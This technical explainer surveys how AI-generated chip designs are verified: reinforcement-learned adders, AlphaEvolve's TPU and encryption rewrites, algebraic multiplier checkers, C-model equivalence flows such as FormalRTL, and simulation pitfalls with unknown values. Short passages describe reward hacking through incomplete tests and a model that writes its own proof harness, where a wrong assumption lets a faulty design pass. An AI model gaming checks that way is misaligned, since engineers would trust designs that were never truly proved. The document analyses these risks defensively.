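Combining the inputs one at a time takes three units, and y₃ depends on all of them. A faster arrangement uses four units, but no signal passes through more than two. A prefix graph is a diagram of such units and their connections. For 32-bit adders, there are up to 2⁴⁶⁵ ways to choose the units, though not all of them give a legal graph.

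*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to search this space at Nvidia. Under its legality rule, a unit labeled (i, j) covers positions i down to j and must combine exactly two blocks, (i, k) and (k − 1, j), where i ≥ k > j, so the blocks meet with no gap or overlap. If every unit obeys this rule, the carry out of position i includes each position from i to 0 exactly once, and the grouping cannot affect the answer.

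The agent adds or removes one unit of a graph at a time, and a fixed procedure repairs the result. For example, if the agent adds the unit (3, 1) to the version that combines inputs one at a time, the new unit has to combine x₃ with the block (2, 1). That block does not exist yet, so the procedure adds it as well. The new adder may be larger or slower than the old one, but it still adds correctly.

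The reward is the reduction in area and delay after a synthesis tool processes the circuit. Synthesis took about 36 seconds per 64-bit adder, so Roy and colleagues ran many copies of the tool in parallel, and training took about five days. Over much of the range of speeds, their 32-bit adders were 2 to 8 percent smaller than the best earlier designs at the same delay, and the largest saving was 16.0 percent. The 64-bit adders saved up to 30.2 percent of the area.

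Roy and colleagues trained the agent with open-source tools, then checked whether the results carried over by running seven of its adders through a commercial tool with an industrial 8-nanometer cell library. The adders were both smaller and faster than the tool's own at every target except the fastest. The agent did not optimize power, and it assumed that all input bits arrive at the same time, which is often untrue inside a larger circuit.

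Agents were also trained on a simple formula for area and delay instead of synthesis results. The resulting adders scored very well on the formula, but after synthesis some older designs were both smaller and faster. An inaccurate formula can lead this kind of search to a large or slow adder, but not to one that adds incorrectly.

The guarantee covers only the graph. Other programs turn the graph into logic gates and then resize and copy gates to make the circuit faster, and a bug in one of them could still produce a wrong adder. An ordinary equivalence check would normally catch this with little computation, because adders have many internal points that can be matched between the two versions being compared.

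Nvidia later used AI-designed arithmetic in products. According to ALLPCB, an electronics site that appears to repeat Nvidia's own account, the company's Hopper GPU contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, counting repeated copies of the same design. The site also describes a 64-bit adder from PrefixRL that is 25 percent smaller than a comparable one from a leading design tool.

### AlphaEvolve and the TPU

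Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that freely rewrites programs. Gemini language models propose changes, automatic evaluators score each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. One of its tasks was to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. Engineers had already heavily optimized the circuit's Verilog, but the agent found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Google integrated the rewrite into an upcoming TPU.

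Google DeepMind says the proposal had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google adds that TPU designers validated the change. Google also reports that synthesis tools later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the rewrite probably made little difference to the finished chip. According to Google, the benefit was finding the saving early, in source code that hardware engineers can read.

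The difficulty of the check depends on why the bits are unnecessary. The sum of four 8-bit numbers is at most 1,020, which fits in 10 bits, so a circuit that stores it in 12 bits can lose two without changing any result. An equivalence checker could prove this from the circuit alone. If the rest of the chip never sends in a number above 100, 9 bits are enough, but a checker given only this circuit would report a counterexample with larger inputs. The engineers would have to give the checker the limit as an assumption and prove separately that the rest of the chip never exceeds it. Google has not said which case applied.

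Google has also not disclosed whether the verification was simulation or a formal proof, what reference the designers used, or whether the check ran on every proposal or only the final one. It has not published the size of the circuit or the number of incorrect proposals the check rejected.

Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the agent as "a regular tool" for optimizing the next generation of TPUs. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says the agent proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. The update doesn't explain how Google verified this circuit. Engineers are least able to judge a counterintuitive design by reading it, so a proof would be more useful here than for a change that removes a few bits. Google's chip designers may well have run an equivalence check, which is standard practice, but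 outsiders cannot cite the circuit as a known case of a design that had to pass a formal proof before it was used.

Google also used the same agent to speed up a matrix multiplication program used to train Gemini. The agent could change only how the program divided the matrices into smaller pieces, not the mathematical operation, so its changes were correct by construction. The new program ran 23 percent faster.

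### When no equivalence checker is available

Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, let AlphaEvolve rewrite TPU software freely, without a formal tool to check the results. They wanted to speed up a form of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. The best result made one central operation 2.5 times as fast. For this operation, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected answers. For a second encryption scheme, it used a hidden set of fixed test cases. A programmer reviews the winning version before it goes into the library.

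They write that a program could in principle check that the new code is equivalent to the old, but that doing so is "currently an unsolved research problem". They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that their code, unlike RTL, passes through hundreds of compiler steps before it runs. Chip designers have an advantage because they can buy an equivalence checker.

In early attempts to optimize a basic logic operation, the tests also failed to cover all values of a three-input lookup table. Gorantala and colleagues had to make the evaluator check every value, and they say such thorough tests are essential to prevent reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Incomplete tests are a more serious problem than the bad formula that misled the adder search, because the winning program could be wrong as well as slow.

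One of the agent's best changes nearly halved the remaining run time by removing a conversion of some values to 8-bit integers. The change is safe because the values always lie between 0 and 255, and the existing number format represents all of them exactly. As with the TPU circuit, the correctness of the change can depend on a fact about the inputs that does not appear in the changed lines.

*RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, applies free rewriting to hardware, with checks that weaken as the circuits grow. Its main example is a multiplier for 16-bit floating-point numbers. The 2³² possible input pairs are few enough to simulate, so the team ran every pair through the netlists of the best designs, which amounts to a proof. The search reduced area by 34 percent and delay by 38 percent from the starting design. It cost about 65 dollars, including an estimated 41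 cents of computing for the verification.

A 32-bit floating-point adder has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the researchers tested 16 million pairs. They also optimized 14 smaller public benchmark designs and ran equivalence checks on the best results, except for two cases with 32-bit multipliers, where they simulated a million inputs instead. If both operands have 32 bits, a million inputs cover about one in 18 trillion of the possible pairs.

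### Why multipliers are hard

A multiplier works in three stages. It first forms partial products by ANDing each bit of one number with each bit of the other, so a 64-bit multiplier can have 4,096 of them. An accumulator then adds these until only two rows remain, and a final adder adds the two rows. Designers can arrange each stage in many ways. Two accumulators that add the same bits in a different order produce different intermediate sums, so an equivalence checker finds few matching wires between the partial products and the outputs, and is left with a large formula full of XORs. Binary decision diagrams, an older way to represent Boolean functions, often run out of memory on multipliers.

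An experiment in *ReVEAL* shows how much the arrangement of the reference multiplier affects checking time. The test circuit was a 64-bit multiplier that a synthesis tool had already optimized, and all the reference multipliers computed the same products. Checking it against a reference with the same three stages took about 3 seconds. When the reference had a different kind of final adder, the check took from about 3 seconds to 5,083 seconds, depending on the adder. With a different accumulator, it timed out.

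### Multiplication as algebra

Algebraic methods replace the reference circuit with a formula. They treat each bit as the number 0 or 1, and each logic gate as a small polynomial. For example, NOT a is 1 − a, a AND b is ab, and a XOR b is a + b − 2ab.

A half adder is a circuit that adds two bits. Its sum bit s is a XOR b, and its carry bit c is a AND b. Its polynomials give

2c + s = 2ab + (a + b − 2ab) = a + b

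The products cancel, so a tool that finds 2c + s can replace it with a + b. A full adder, which also takes an incoming carry d, has a similar identity, a + b + d = 2c + s.

A two-bit multiplier takes the numbers 2a₁ + a₀ and 2b₁ + b₀ and produces four output bits, r₃ to r₀. One half adder adds a₀b₁ and a₁b₀, giving the sum r₁ and a carry c. Another adds a₁b₁ and c, giving the sum r₂ and the carry r₃. The lowest output, r₀, is a₀b₀. To verify the circuit, a tool starts with the value of the output and works back towards the inputs:

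1. The output is worth 8r₃ + 4r₂ + 2r₁ + r₀.
2. The second half adder gives 2r₃ + r₂ = a₁b₁ + c, so the value becomes 4a₁b₁ + 4c + 2r₁ + r₀.
3. The first half adder gives 2c + r₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, so the value becomes 4a₁b₁ + 2a₀b₁ + 2a₁b₀ + r₀.
4. Replacing r₀ with a₀b₀ gives 4a₁b₁ + 2a₀b₁ + 2a₁b₀ + a₀b₀.

This is (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀) multiplied out, so when the tool subtracts the intended product, the remainder is 0. The circuit is therefore correct for all 16 inputs.

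An incorrect circuit leaves a nonzero remainder. For example, suppose an OR gate computes r₂ where there should be an XOR gate. Since x OR y is x + y − xy, the remainder is 4a₀a₁b₀b₁. This is 4 when all four input bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the circuit gets every product right except 3 × 3, for which it gives 13 instead of 9.

The method works well as long as the tool can find the adders, but synthesis often breaks them up and shares their parts with other logic. The tool may then have to replace a sum bit and its carry separately, and the expression can grow until it fills the memory. Many of the extra terms always equal 0. In a half adder, for example, the sum s and carry c are never both 1, so any term containing s × c is 0, but a tool that hasn't matched the two bits keeps expanding it.

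### Two recent tools

*Arisca* (Li, Li and Xu, 2026) presents an open-source tool for this problem. The tool looks for half adders more carefully than the usual software does, so that it can delete the terms that are always 0. By default, it also undoes any replacement that makes the expression grow by more than 1 percent and tries another. Seven copies run in parallel with different settings, and no single setting was the fastest on more than 82 of the 310 test circuits.

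Li and colleagues tested 64-bit multipliers from three public sources, both as generated and after each of two ABC optimization scripts, resyn3 and dc2. The table shows how many multipliers each tool verified within 10,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Tool | As generated | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
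| AMulet 2.2 | 243 | 23 | 7 |

Even the best tools fail on more than a quarter of the circuits after dc2 optimization, so an acceptance check that relied on them would reject many correct multipliers.

Li and colleagues also verified a signed 127-by-129-bit multiplier in 35 seconds. A 63-by-65-bit unit that multiplies two numbers and adds a third took 2.4 seconds, and a dot product of two lists of sixteen 8-bit numbers took 0.3 seconds. These circuits resemble the ones in AI chips more closely than a plain multiplier does, but a generator produced them. The times for the multiplier benchmarks are for the fastest of seven copies, not their total. Arisca handles only addition and multiplication, so floating-point units, which also shift and round, need other methods.

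*ReVEAL* combines algebra with ordinary equivalence checking. It uses a library of 64 reference multipliers for each width, verified beforehand with AMulet, which works much better on circuits that no synthesis tool has optimized. Given an optimized multiplier, a neural network predicts the type of accumulator and final adder from small parts of the circuit near the lowest and highest output bits. A simple rule identifies the type of partial products. The tool then picks the three most likely references and checks the circuit against them in parallel, using Kissat and two methods from ABC.

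The network identified every accumulator correctly. It found the final adder on its first guess 85 percent of the time and within its top three guesses 98 percent of the time. As with the candidate invariants in sequential checking, a wrong guess slows verification but doesn't make its result wrong.

With limits of one hour and 8 gigabytes of memory, the tool verified all 128 optimized 64-bit multipliers and 127 of the 128 optimized 128-bit ones, timing out on the other. It averaged 174 seconds, compared with 936 for DynPhaseOrderOpt. On eight 128-bit multipliers that had been optimized much more heavily, the tool took between 25 and 212 seconds.

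It also found every bug in a set of deliberately damaged 64-bit multipliers, usually in a fraction of a second. This was an easy test because its developers kept only circuits whose bugs random simulation had already exposed. A multiplier that fails on a single input would be a better test.

The checkers can have bugs. Both papers found that RevSCA-2.0 reported some correct multipliers as wrong. Li and colleagues also found that AMulet sometimes replaces the final adder incorrectly, which corrupts the circuit it is checking. Bugs like these could lead a company to reject a good design or accept a bad one. *ReVEAL* addresses this by providing certificates for both parts of its argument, the algebraic proof of each reference and the SAT result when Kissat supplies it. Separate certified programs can check these certificates.

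There are no published results for either tool on multipliers designed by AI, and new designs are a particular problem for a method that relies on a library of known ones. The neural network was trained on multipliers 32 to 60 bits wide and tested on wider ones, but the generators and their architectures were the same. If an agent invented an accumulator unlike any in the library, the check would probably time out, as it did with the wrong accumulator above. Arisca doesn't need to recognize the architecture, but it must find enough adders. A correct but counterintuitive multiplier of the kind Dean describes could therefore have no automatic proof.

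Arnold and colleagues tell their agent to write multiplication and addition as plain `*` and `+` while it restructures the surrounding logic, because a model easily makes mistakes when it writes multipliers and adders itself. A separate program then fills in the operators from a library of standard multiplier and adder structures, trying 180 combinations of structure and target speed for each design.

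## Checking hardware against a C++ reference model

A tool can check a multiplier against a formula because arithmetic defines the correct product. Many new blocks have neither such a formula nor earlier RTL to compare with. For example, before anyone could build an adder for HiFloat8, an 8-bit number format that Huawei uses in its AI chips, somebody had to decide how to round the sums. A short program records that decision more exactly than a written description.

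Chip companies often already have a C or C++ version of a design's algorithm. Architects write it to try out ideas before they commit to a circuit, and verification engineers later run it to get the expected outputs for RTL tests. It also runs much faster than an RTL simulation, so engineers can put it through many more tests. Some teams use SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (Kubavat, 2026) notes that companies also boot a chip's firmware on such models before the chip exists. A model that has been used this much is a good candidate for the reference design.

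*Datapath Verification via Word-Level E-Graph Rewriting* (2023) describes a flow, standard in the industry, in which one developer writes the C++ model from the specification without any contact with the designer who writes the RTL. If the two read the specification differently, the check fails and somebody has to find out who was right. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) notes that a trusted reference is often unavailable for a new design, in which case somebody has to write one or check properties instead.

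### The same answer, some ticks later

A C++ function has no clock. It returns its result, and the language has no way to state how many ticks that took, as Olmos, Gerl and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Non-friendly Formal Verification Designs*, a paper from the chipmaker Infineon, point out. A pipelined circuit delivers the result several ticks after the inputs arrive, and may accept new inputs on every tick in between. Comparing the two tick by tick makes no sense, so engineers compare transactions. A transaction is one complete operation, from the inputs going in to the result coming out. For a circuit that always takes L ticks, transaction equivalence means

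out(t + L) = f(in(t)) for every tick t and every allowed input

where f is the C++ function. A divider may take longer for some numbers than for others. Olmos and colleagues therefore let engineers attach a condition to each comparison, for example that the circuit is signaling a finished result, along with a delay for each input and output.

To prove such a statement, a tool makes L copies of the circuit's logic, one for each tick, and connects the registers of each copy to the next. This turns the pipeline into one large combinational circuit. The tool also translates the C++ function into logic, with its loops written out in full, and joins the two in a miter. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that works this way. In one test, the tool proved that a C++ bubble sort and a circuit for bitonic sorting, a very different algorithm, always produce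 the same order.

### A harness for a pipelined adder

Suppose a chip has to add the lengths of two messages, each at most 40,000 bytes. The adder below does this over two clock cycles.

```verilog
module adder (input clk, input [15:0] a, input [15:0] b,
              output reg [16:0] sum);
  reg [8:0] low;
  reg [7:0] ahigh, bhigh;
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    low   <= a[7:0] + b[7:0];
    ahigh <= a[15:8];
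    bhigh <= b[15:8];
    sum   <= {{1'b0, ahigh} + bhigh + low[8], low[7:0]};
  end
endmodule
```

On the first tick, the circuit adds the lower halves and keeps their carry in the top bit of `low`. On the second, it adds the upper halves and that carry. The `1'b0` puts an extra 0 in front of `ahigh` to make room for the final carry.

A harness is a small program that connects the circuit to the reference function and states what to compare. Here is one in the style of hw-cbmc, an academic tool that checks Verilog against C:

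```c
void set_inputs();
void next_timeframe();
struct module_adder { unsigned a, b, sum; };
extern struct module_adder adder;

unsigned add(unsigned a, unsigned b) { return a + b; }

int main() {
  unsigned a, b;
  __CPROVER_assume(a <= 40000 && b <= 40000);
  adder.a = a;  adder.b = b;  set_inputs();
  next_timeframe();
  next_timeframe();
  assert(adder.sum == add(a, b));
}
```

The variables `a` and `b` have no assigned values, so the tool must consider every possible value. The assumption excludes lengths above 40,000. Each call to `next_timeframe()` advances the Verilog circuit by one step, according to the CPROVER Manual's *Hardware and Software Equivalence and Co-Verification*, so the two calls encode the latency. The last line compares the outputs.

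The adder above passes this check. If a designer left out the `1'b0`, Verilog would compute the upper half in 8 bits and drop the final carry. The solver would then return a counterexample such as 40,000 and 30,000, for which the circuit gives 4,464 instead of 70,000.

The harness checks only one addition, so the registers' starting contents matter. A check that begins in the reset state covers only the first addition after a reset, so a circuit that fails to clear state between operations could pass. Kubavat avoids this by letting the registers start with any contents while the reset is inactive, so one successful check also covers every later operation.

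### FormalRTL

Zheng and colleagues call the use of language models in equivalence checking relatively immature compared with their use in writing properties. The most developed system that uses a C model as the reference is *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presented in March by a team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Southeast University and Huawei. It takes a C model and an English specification and produces RTL that hw-cbmc has checked against the C model.

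First, the compiler Clang works out which functions in the C model call which others. It bundles each function with the constants and type definitions it needs, and GPT-4.1 rewrites the specification into a separate one for each function. The system then builds one RTL module per function, starting with those that call nothing else. By the time it reaches the top of the design, it has checked all the modules below.

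For each module, GPT-5 writes both the RTL and the harness, including the number of ticks to wait. If hw-cbmc finds a counterexample, a script cuts the report down to the function and signals that disagree, and GPT-4.1 proposes a patch. GPT-5 takes over if the problem persists after five rounds. After 20 rounds the run counts as a failure.

The test cases were arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which store a value as a fraction and an exponent. Li and colleagues took the C code for 16-bit operations from SoftFloat, a widely used library from Berkeley, and wrote the HiFloat8 models themselves. They ran the system 20 times on each of the resulting 23 modules. The largest complete design had more than 1,100 lines of RTL. In the selected results below, "sequential" means that the specification required a result after a stated number of ticks.

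| Module | Correct at first attempt | Correct within 20 repair rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit subtraction of magnitudes | 5% | 95% |
| 16-bit addition, top level | 65% | 100% |
| 16-bit multiplication, top level | 15% | 95% |
| HiFloat8 addition | 70% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 addition, sequential | 20% | 70% |
| HiFloat8 multiplication | 95% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 multiplication, sequential | 60% | 80% |

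Averaged over all 23 modules, the first attempt passed 49 percent of the time and the repaired version 96 percent. Newer models might do better at the first attempt. The top-level figures overstate the success a user would see, because each of those runs started with the lower modules already proved. Li and colleagues score a complete design by multiplying the pass rates of its parts. For 16-bit addition, whose two largest parts reached 85 and 95 percent, this gives about 81 percent.

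The sequential modules were clearly harder. Excluding failed runs, which Li and colleagues count as 40 rounds when they compute averages, HiFloat8 addition took about six rounds on average and multiplication about two. The failed runs had gone 20 rounds without converging, so a higher limit might not have helped many of them.

On one module that normalizes HiFloat8 numbers, the full system succeeded in 95 percent of runs, compared with 55 percent without counterexamples to guide the repairs.

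Li and colleagues also compared their planning method with a version that received the C model only as text inside the specification and had to write and repair the whole design at once. Both versions used the same checker and had similar repair budgets. The text-only version needed fewer rounds on the smallest of the four designs, which rounds a number to an integer, but it never produced a correct design for 16-bit addition. Li and colleagues credit the planning method alone for the difference, but splitting the design also gave hw-cbmc smaller proofs and produced counterexamples that pointed to one small module, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

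The circuits passed the check but were larger and slower than versions that engineers had optimized. The HiFloat8 multiplier was 37 percent larger and 85 percent slower, and the 16-bit multiplier was 21 percent larger and 42 percent slower. Engineers could use the circuits as correct starting points and verify each later improvement with ordinary RTL-to-RTL equivalence checking.

### When the model writes the harness

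In FormalRTL, the language model that writes the design also writes part of the check. If the model typed 4000 instead of 40000 in the adder harness, the proof would cover only sums up to 8,000. The adder that loses its final carry is correct for all of those sums, so the proof would succeed. An assumption that no input can satisfy would make the proof vacuous, so any circuit would pass.

A wrong latency is usually easier to notice. If the harness waits one tick instead of two, the correct adder fails. But the repair loop may then turn it into a one-tick adder, which passes but doesn't match the pipeline that the rest of the chip expects. Li and colleagues describe the number of ticks as a way to control pipeline depth, so an error in that number affects the design as well as the proof.

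FormalRTL tries to prevent such mistakes by showing example harnesses to the language model. Li and colleagues do not report how many harnesses were wrong. If a company used the system to decide whether designs could proceed, an engineer would need to approve each harness and prevent the repair agent from changing it.

A later system by some of the same researchers adds this approval. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update*, call the C model and harness together an executable contract. An agent drafts the contract, and tests check whether its assumptions exclude too much or too little, whether it waits the right number of ticks and whether it compares all the outputs. A human designer must then approve it before any AI model changes the RTL.

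One experiment tested this approach on a block that computes dot products of 32 pairs of numbers and had to support an additional number format. Preparing and reviewing the new contract took about one person-day. With the contract fixed, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced a design that passed within 20 repair rounds, while the other models failed. GPT-5.4 took two rounds and 91 minutes, and cost $15.65. The experiment measured only the work after approval, so it does not show how often reviewers miss bad assumptions. Still, a harness of a dozen lines is much easier to review than the hundreds of lines of RTL it checks.

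### Errors in the C model

The C model, like any reference design, can be wrong. FormalRTL repairs the RTL until it matches the model, without a second person working from the specification who might expose the model's errors. The risk is small for SoftFloat, which has had many users, and larger for the HiFloat8 models, which Li and colleagues wrote for the experiment.

Engineers can check the C model first. Olmos and colleagues turn the requirements into assertions in C and prove them with CBMC, a checker for C programs. For a divider, the assertions state that dividing by zero sets a flag and fills the quotient with ones, and that otherwise the quotient equals a / b. Checks like these took seconds in their experiments, but they catch errors only in behavior that the assertions cover.

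Where a published standard defines the function, the check can be more complete. Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2016) checked a floating-point unit that the chip designer Arm intended for a future graphics processor (*Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model*). They first proved the operations in Arm's C model equivalent to a reference built from the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic. When they compared the RTL with the C model, they found that the minimum and maximum operations gave wrong results if both inputs were NaN ("not a number"). Each of these RTL checks took less than a minute.

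Mukherjee and colleagues also split the problem into cases, such as two infinities or two NaNs, by adding an assumption for each. This makes proofs faster but can leave gaps. For example, the case with two infinities doesn't include infinity plus an ordinary number. They also ran the check without splitting, which covers such combinations.

A C++ program may also have no defined meaning for some inputs. Kubavat had written a reference function that multiplied two unsigned 16-bit numbers. C++ first converts both to signed integers, which usually have 32 bits and a maximum of about 2.1 billion. The product can reach 4.3 billion, and the language does not define what happens when a result exceeds the maximum. Tests with one compiler had never shown a problem. Kubavat's tool exposed the error because it adds a one-bit output that turns to 1 whenever the C++ does something undefined, and the proof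 must show that this output always stays at 0.

Kubavat's main project translates in the opposite direction, from existing RTL to SystemC. Its first checker approved two wrong translations because it read the generated C++ by SystemVerilog's rules. In SystemVerilog, adding two 8-bit numbers and halving the sum for an 8-bit output drops the carry, so 255 and 255 give 127. C++ keeps the carry and gives 255, but the checker dropped it on both sides and found them equal. The checker also built one side from the translator's own intermediate data, so it could carry over the translator's mistakes. Its replacement reads the C++ by C++ rules and rejected all 17 deliberately altered models that simulation had shown to be wrong. The new checker still shares a Verilog parser with the translator, and simulation found three bugs in that parser that the checker missed.

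### Circuits without a single result

FormalRTL's test cases are all arithmetic, and Li and colleagues left more complex control logic to later work. *EquivFusion* also excludes designs that consist mostly of control. An arbiter, which decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection next, shows why. Its correct output depends on earlier requests and which ones are still waiting, so a check can't simply match a single input to a result a fixed number of ticks later. A C++ model could track the waiting requests, but the check would have to relate the model's memory to the circuit's registers after every tick, as in sequential equivalence checking. Engineers more often write properties for such blocks.

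### The commercial tools

Synopsys sells VC Formal Datapath Validation for this task, based on a tool called Hector, and Cadence sells Jasper C2RTL. Siemens's SLEC, which appeared earlier as a sequential checker, also compares RTL with C++. All three suit a company better than hw-cbmc, but Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2016 that Hector and SLEC were ineffective when the C and the RTL had very different structures, because both tools depended on finding matching points inside the two designs. Their tool, hw-cbmc, puts both designs into a single formula, so it needs no matches but gives the solver less help. *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025) adds that SLEC requires extensive setup and a high-quality software model.

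Olmos and colleagues compared the run time of an unnamed commercial tool of this type with that of property checking, in which engineers state the arithmetic as properties of the RTL. The time limit was 24 hours.

| Design | Proving the C model's assertions | Comparing RTL with C | Property checking of RTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplier with several modes | 1.1 s | 194 s | No result |
| Floating-point multiplier | 4.9 s | 41 s | No comparable result |
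| Quadratic polynomial | 0.03 s | 138 s | No result |
| Error-correcting code, 32 bits | 0.97 s | 5.7 s | 17 s |
| Error-correcting code, 64 bits | 1 s | No result | About 4.4 hours |

The last row shows that a C model does not always make the proof easier. Olmos and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the C version, which they consider too abstract for the tool to relate to the circuit. When a proof stalls like this, engineers can write intermediate designs, each a little closer to the RTL, and prove each design equivalent to the next. *Datapath Verification via Word-Level E-Graph Rewriting* calls such a chain a waterfall. If every proof succeeds, the first and last designs are also equivalent.

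### Tests in place of a proof

*Shift-Left High-Level Synthesis Verification via Knowledge-Augmented LLM Agent* (Xiao, Lang and colleagues, 2026) uses tests to approximate a proof of equivalence. High-level synthesis tools turn C into RTL, but they accept only a restricted kind of C, so a person or a model first has to rewrite the original program. The system compares the original with the rewritten C before synthesis and never examines the RTL.

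A language model writes a matching pair of testbenches. KLEE, a program that solves for inputs that reach a chosen branch, adds cases for the parts of the code that the tests missed. The system repeats this until the tests cover at least 95 percent of the code or it runs out of rounds, and then compares the two programs' outputs. On 107 program pairs, coverage averaged 98 percent. Xiao and colleagues also report that 95 percent of testbench pairs fed identical inputs to both programs, which they call "dynamic consistency." This figure doesn't measure how many wrong rewrites the system caught.

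The approach works with ordinary programming tools and can find mismatches, but high coverage is much weaker evidence than a proof. The reference function in the adder harness has one line and no branches, so adding 2 and 3 covers all of it, yet the adder that loses its final carry passes that test.

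## Don't-cares, unknown values and other unspecified behavior

The C models in the previous section return one result for every allowed input. RTL is often less definite. A processor may have an instruction code that no program should use, and its designer may not mind what the circuit does with it. In Verilog, the designer can then write X instead of 0 or 1. The letter X can stand for any of these:

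- A don't-care is an output value that the specification leaves free. The synthesis tool picks 0 or 1, usually whichever saves logic gates, and every copy of the chip then gives that value.
- An unknown is a value that a simulator cannot determine. It exists only in the simulator. As Sutherland, in *I'm Still In Love With My X!*, points out, X has no counterpart in silicon, unlike 0 and 1.
- An unpredictable signal is a physical one. A register without a reset may hold 0 after one power-up and 1 after the next, and an input that nobody connected may read as either.

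Simulators show X in all these cases, but synthesis tools treat any designer-assigned X as a don't-care. Many hidden bugs come from this mismatch.

### An unknown that simulation hides

The decoder below takes a two-bit opcode and decides whether the instruction writes to a register. Opcode 11 is reserved, so the designer leaves `write` as a don't-care for it. A second block should set `illegal` to 1 for that opcode. The only other opcode with a top bit of 1 is 10, a load, which writes to a register, so the designer reasons that the opcode must be the reserved one if its top bit is 1 and `write` is 0.

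```verilog
always @(*)
  case (op)
    2'b00:   write = 1'b0;  // store
    2'b01:   write = 1'b1;  // add
    2'b10:   write = 1'b1;  // load
    default: write = 1'bx;  // reserved
  endcase

always @(*)
  if (write) illegal = 1'b0;
  else       illegal = op[1];
```

When the condition of an `if` is X, a Verilog simulator takes the `else` branch. For opcode 11 it therefore sets `illegal` to 1, as the designer wanted, and a test of all four opcodes passes. The synthesis tool, however, has to replace the X with 0 or 1. If it picks 1, `write` is the OR of the two opcode bits, and if it picks 0, `write` is their XOR.

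| Opcode | `write` in the RTL | `illegal` in simulation | `illegal` with OR | `illegal` with XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | X | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The OR version is cheaper, so the tool will probably choose it. The chip would then never report a reserved opcode.

*The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003) describes bugs of this type at Arm and works through a circuit with the same structure. Two of the circuit's four possible netlists had an output stuck at 0, including the one that Synopsys's synthesis tool would build. Both equivalence checkers that Arm used passed this netlist in their default modes. The netlist correctly implemented the RTL, but the checkers did not detect that it behaved differently from the simulation.

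The same thing can happen without a don't-care. Sutherland describes a program counter with an input that makes it load a new address. A larger design that never needs to load an address leaves this input unconnected. In simulation, the unknown input leads to the `else` branch, which adds 1, so the counter seems to work. On a chip, the input may read as a command to load, and the counter would then take an arbitrary address on every clock cycle.

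*SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) describes a real case of an unknown value in an open-source graphics processor. A register that passes the reset signal to other modules has no reset or initial value. Until the first clock edge, those modules therefore receive an unknown reset and take their `else` branches, which contain the logic for normal operation. Assertions, which are checks written into the code, had been reporting this, but someone had rewritten them to skip unknown inputs so that the test environment could run.

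### An unknown that the chip does not have

Engineers call the behavior above X-optimism because the simulator turns an unknown into a definite value. This is sometimes correct. For example, an AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is, and without this rule many registers would stay at X through a reset in simulation.

The opposite error is X-pessimism, in which the simulator reports an unknown although the chip would work. For example, a register can halve the frequency of a clock by inverting itself on every tick, `half <= ~half`. On a chip it starts at 0 or 1 and works correctly from either value. In simulation it starts at X, and the inverse of X is X, so it stays X and everything that runs on the slower clock may be stuck too. Turpin's smaller example is `a & ~a`, which is always 0 in a real circuit but X in simulation when `a` is X. The simulator has only one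 symbol for every unknown, so it cannot use the fact that the two operands are opposites.

Pessimism doesn't hide bugs, but it wastes engineers' time. They may trace an X back through many lines and clock cycles only to find that the design was fine.

### Registers without a reset

An unknown value after power-up is often harmless. In a pipeline, for example, new data replaces it within a few clock cycles. *Qihe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore defines a register as missing a reset only if the circuit can keep using the register's undefined value forever after a proper reset.

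In their example, a reset sets register `x` to 1 but does not set `y`. On every later tick, `x` takes the old value of `y`, and `y` takes the input if the old `x` was nonzero, or 0 otherwise. The undefined value keeps moving between `y` and `x`. An undefined value can persist this way only in a loop, because otherwise defined values from the inputs eventually reach every register. Their tool looks for registers that lie on such loops and have no reset. By this definition, the clock divider above also has a missing reset, which matters if another block depends on when the slow clock rises.

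The tool found two such registers in a data buffer from the open-source project Verilog-AXIS. One controls whether the buffer drops a packet, and the other holds the address for the next write. The linters that Chen and colleagues considered cannot detect bugs like these. Their tool ran all its analyses on a 1.8-million-line processor design in about five minutes. However, it has to predict which variables will become registers, and it can miss a bug if it predicts wrongly.

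A combinational equivalence check would not find a missing reset if the reference design also lacks that reset. The check assumes that paired registers start with equal values, but on a real chip registers without a reset start with arbitrary values.

### Incomplete case statements

If the designer deletes the `default` line from the decoder, the reserved opcode 11 matches no line, so in Verilog `write` keeps its previous value. The synthesis tool implements this with a latch, a storage element that is not triggered by a clock edge. As a result, `write` is 1 when the reserved opcode follows an add and 0 when it follows a store. An equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist passes because both have this unintended storage.

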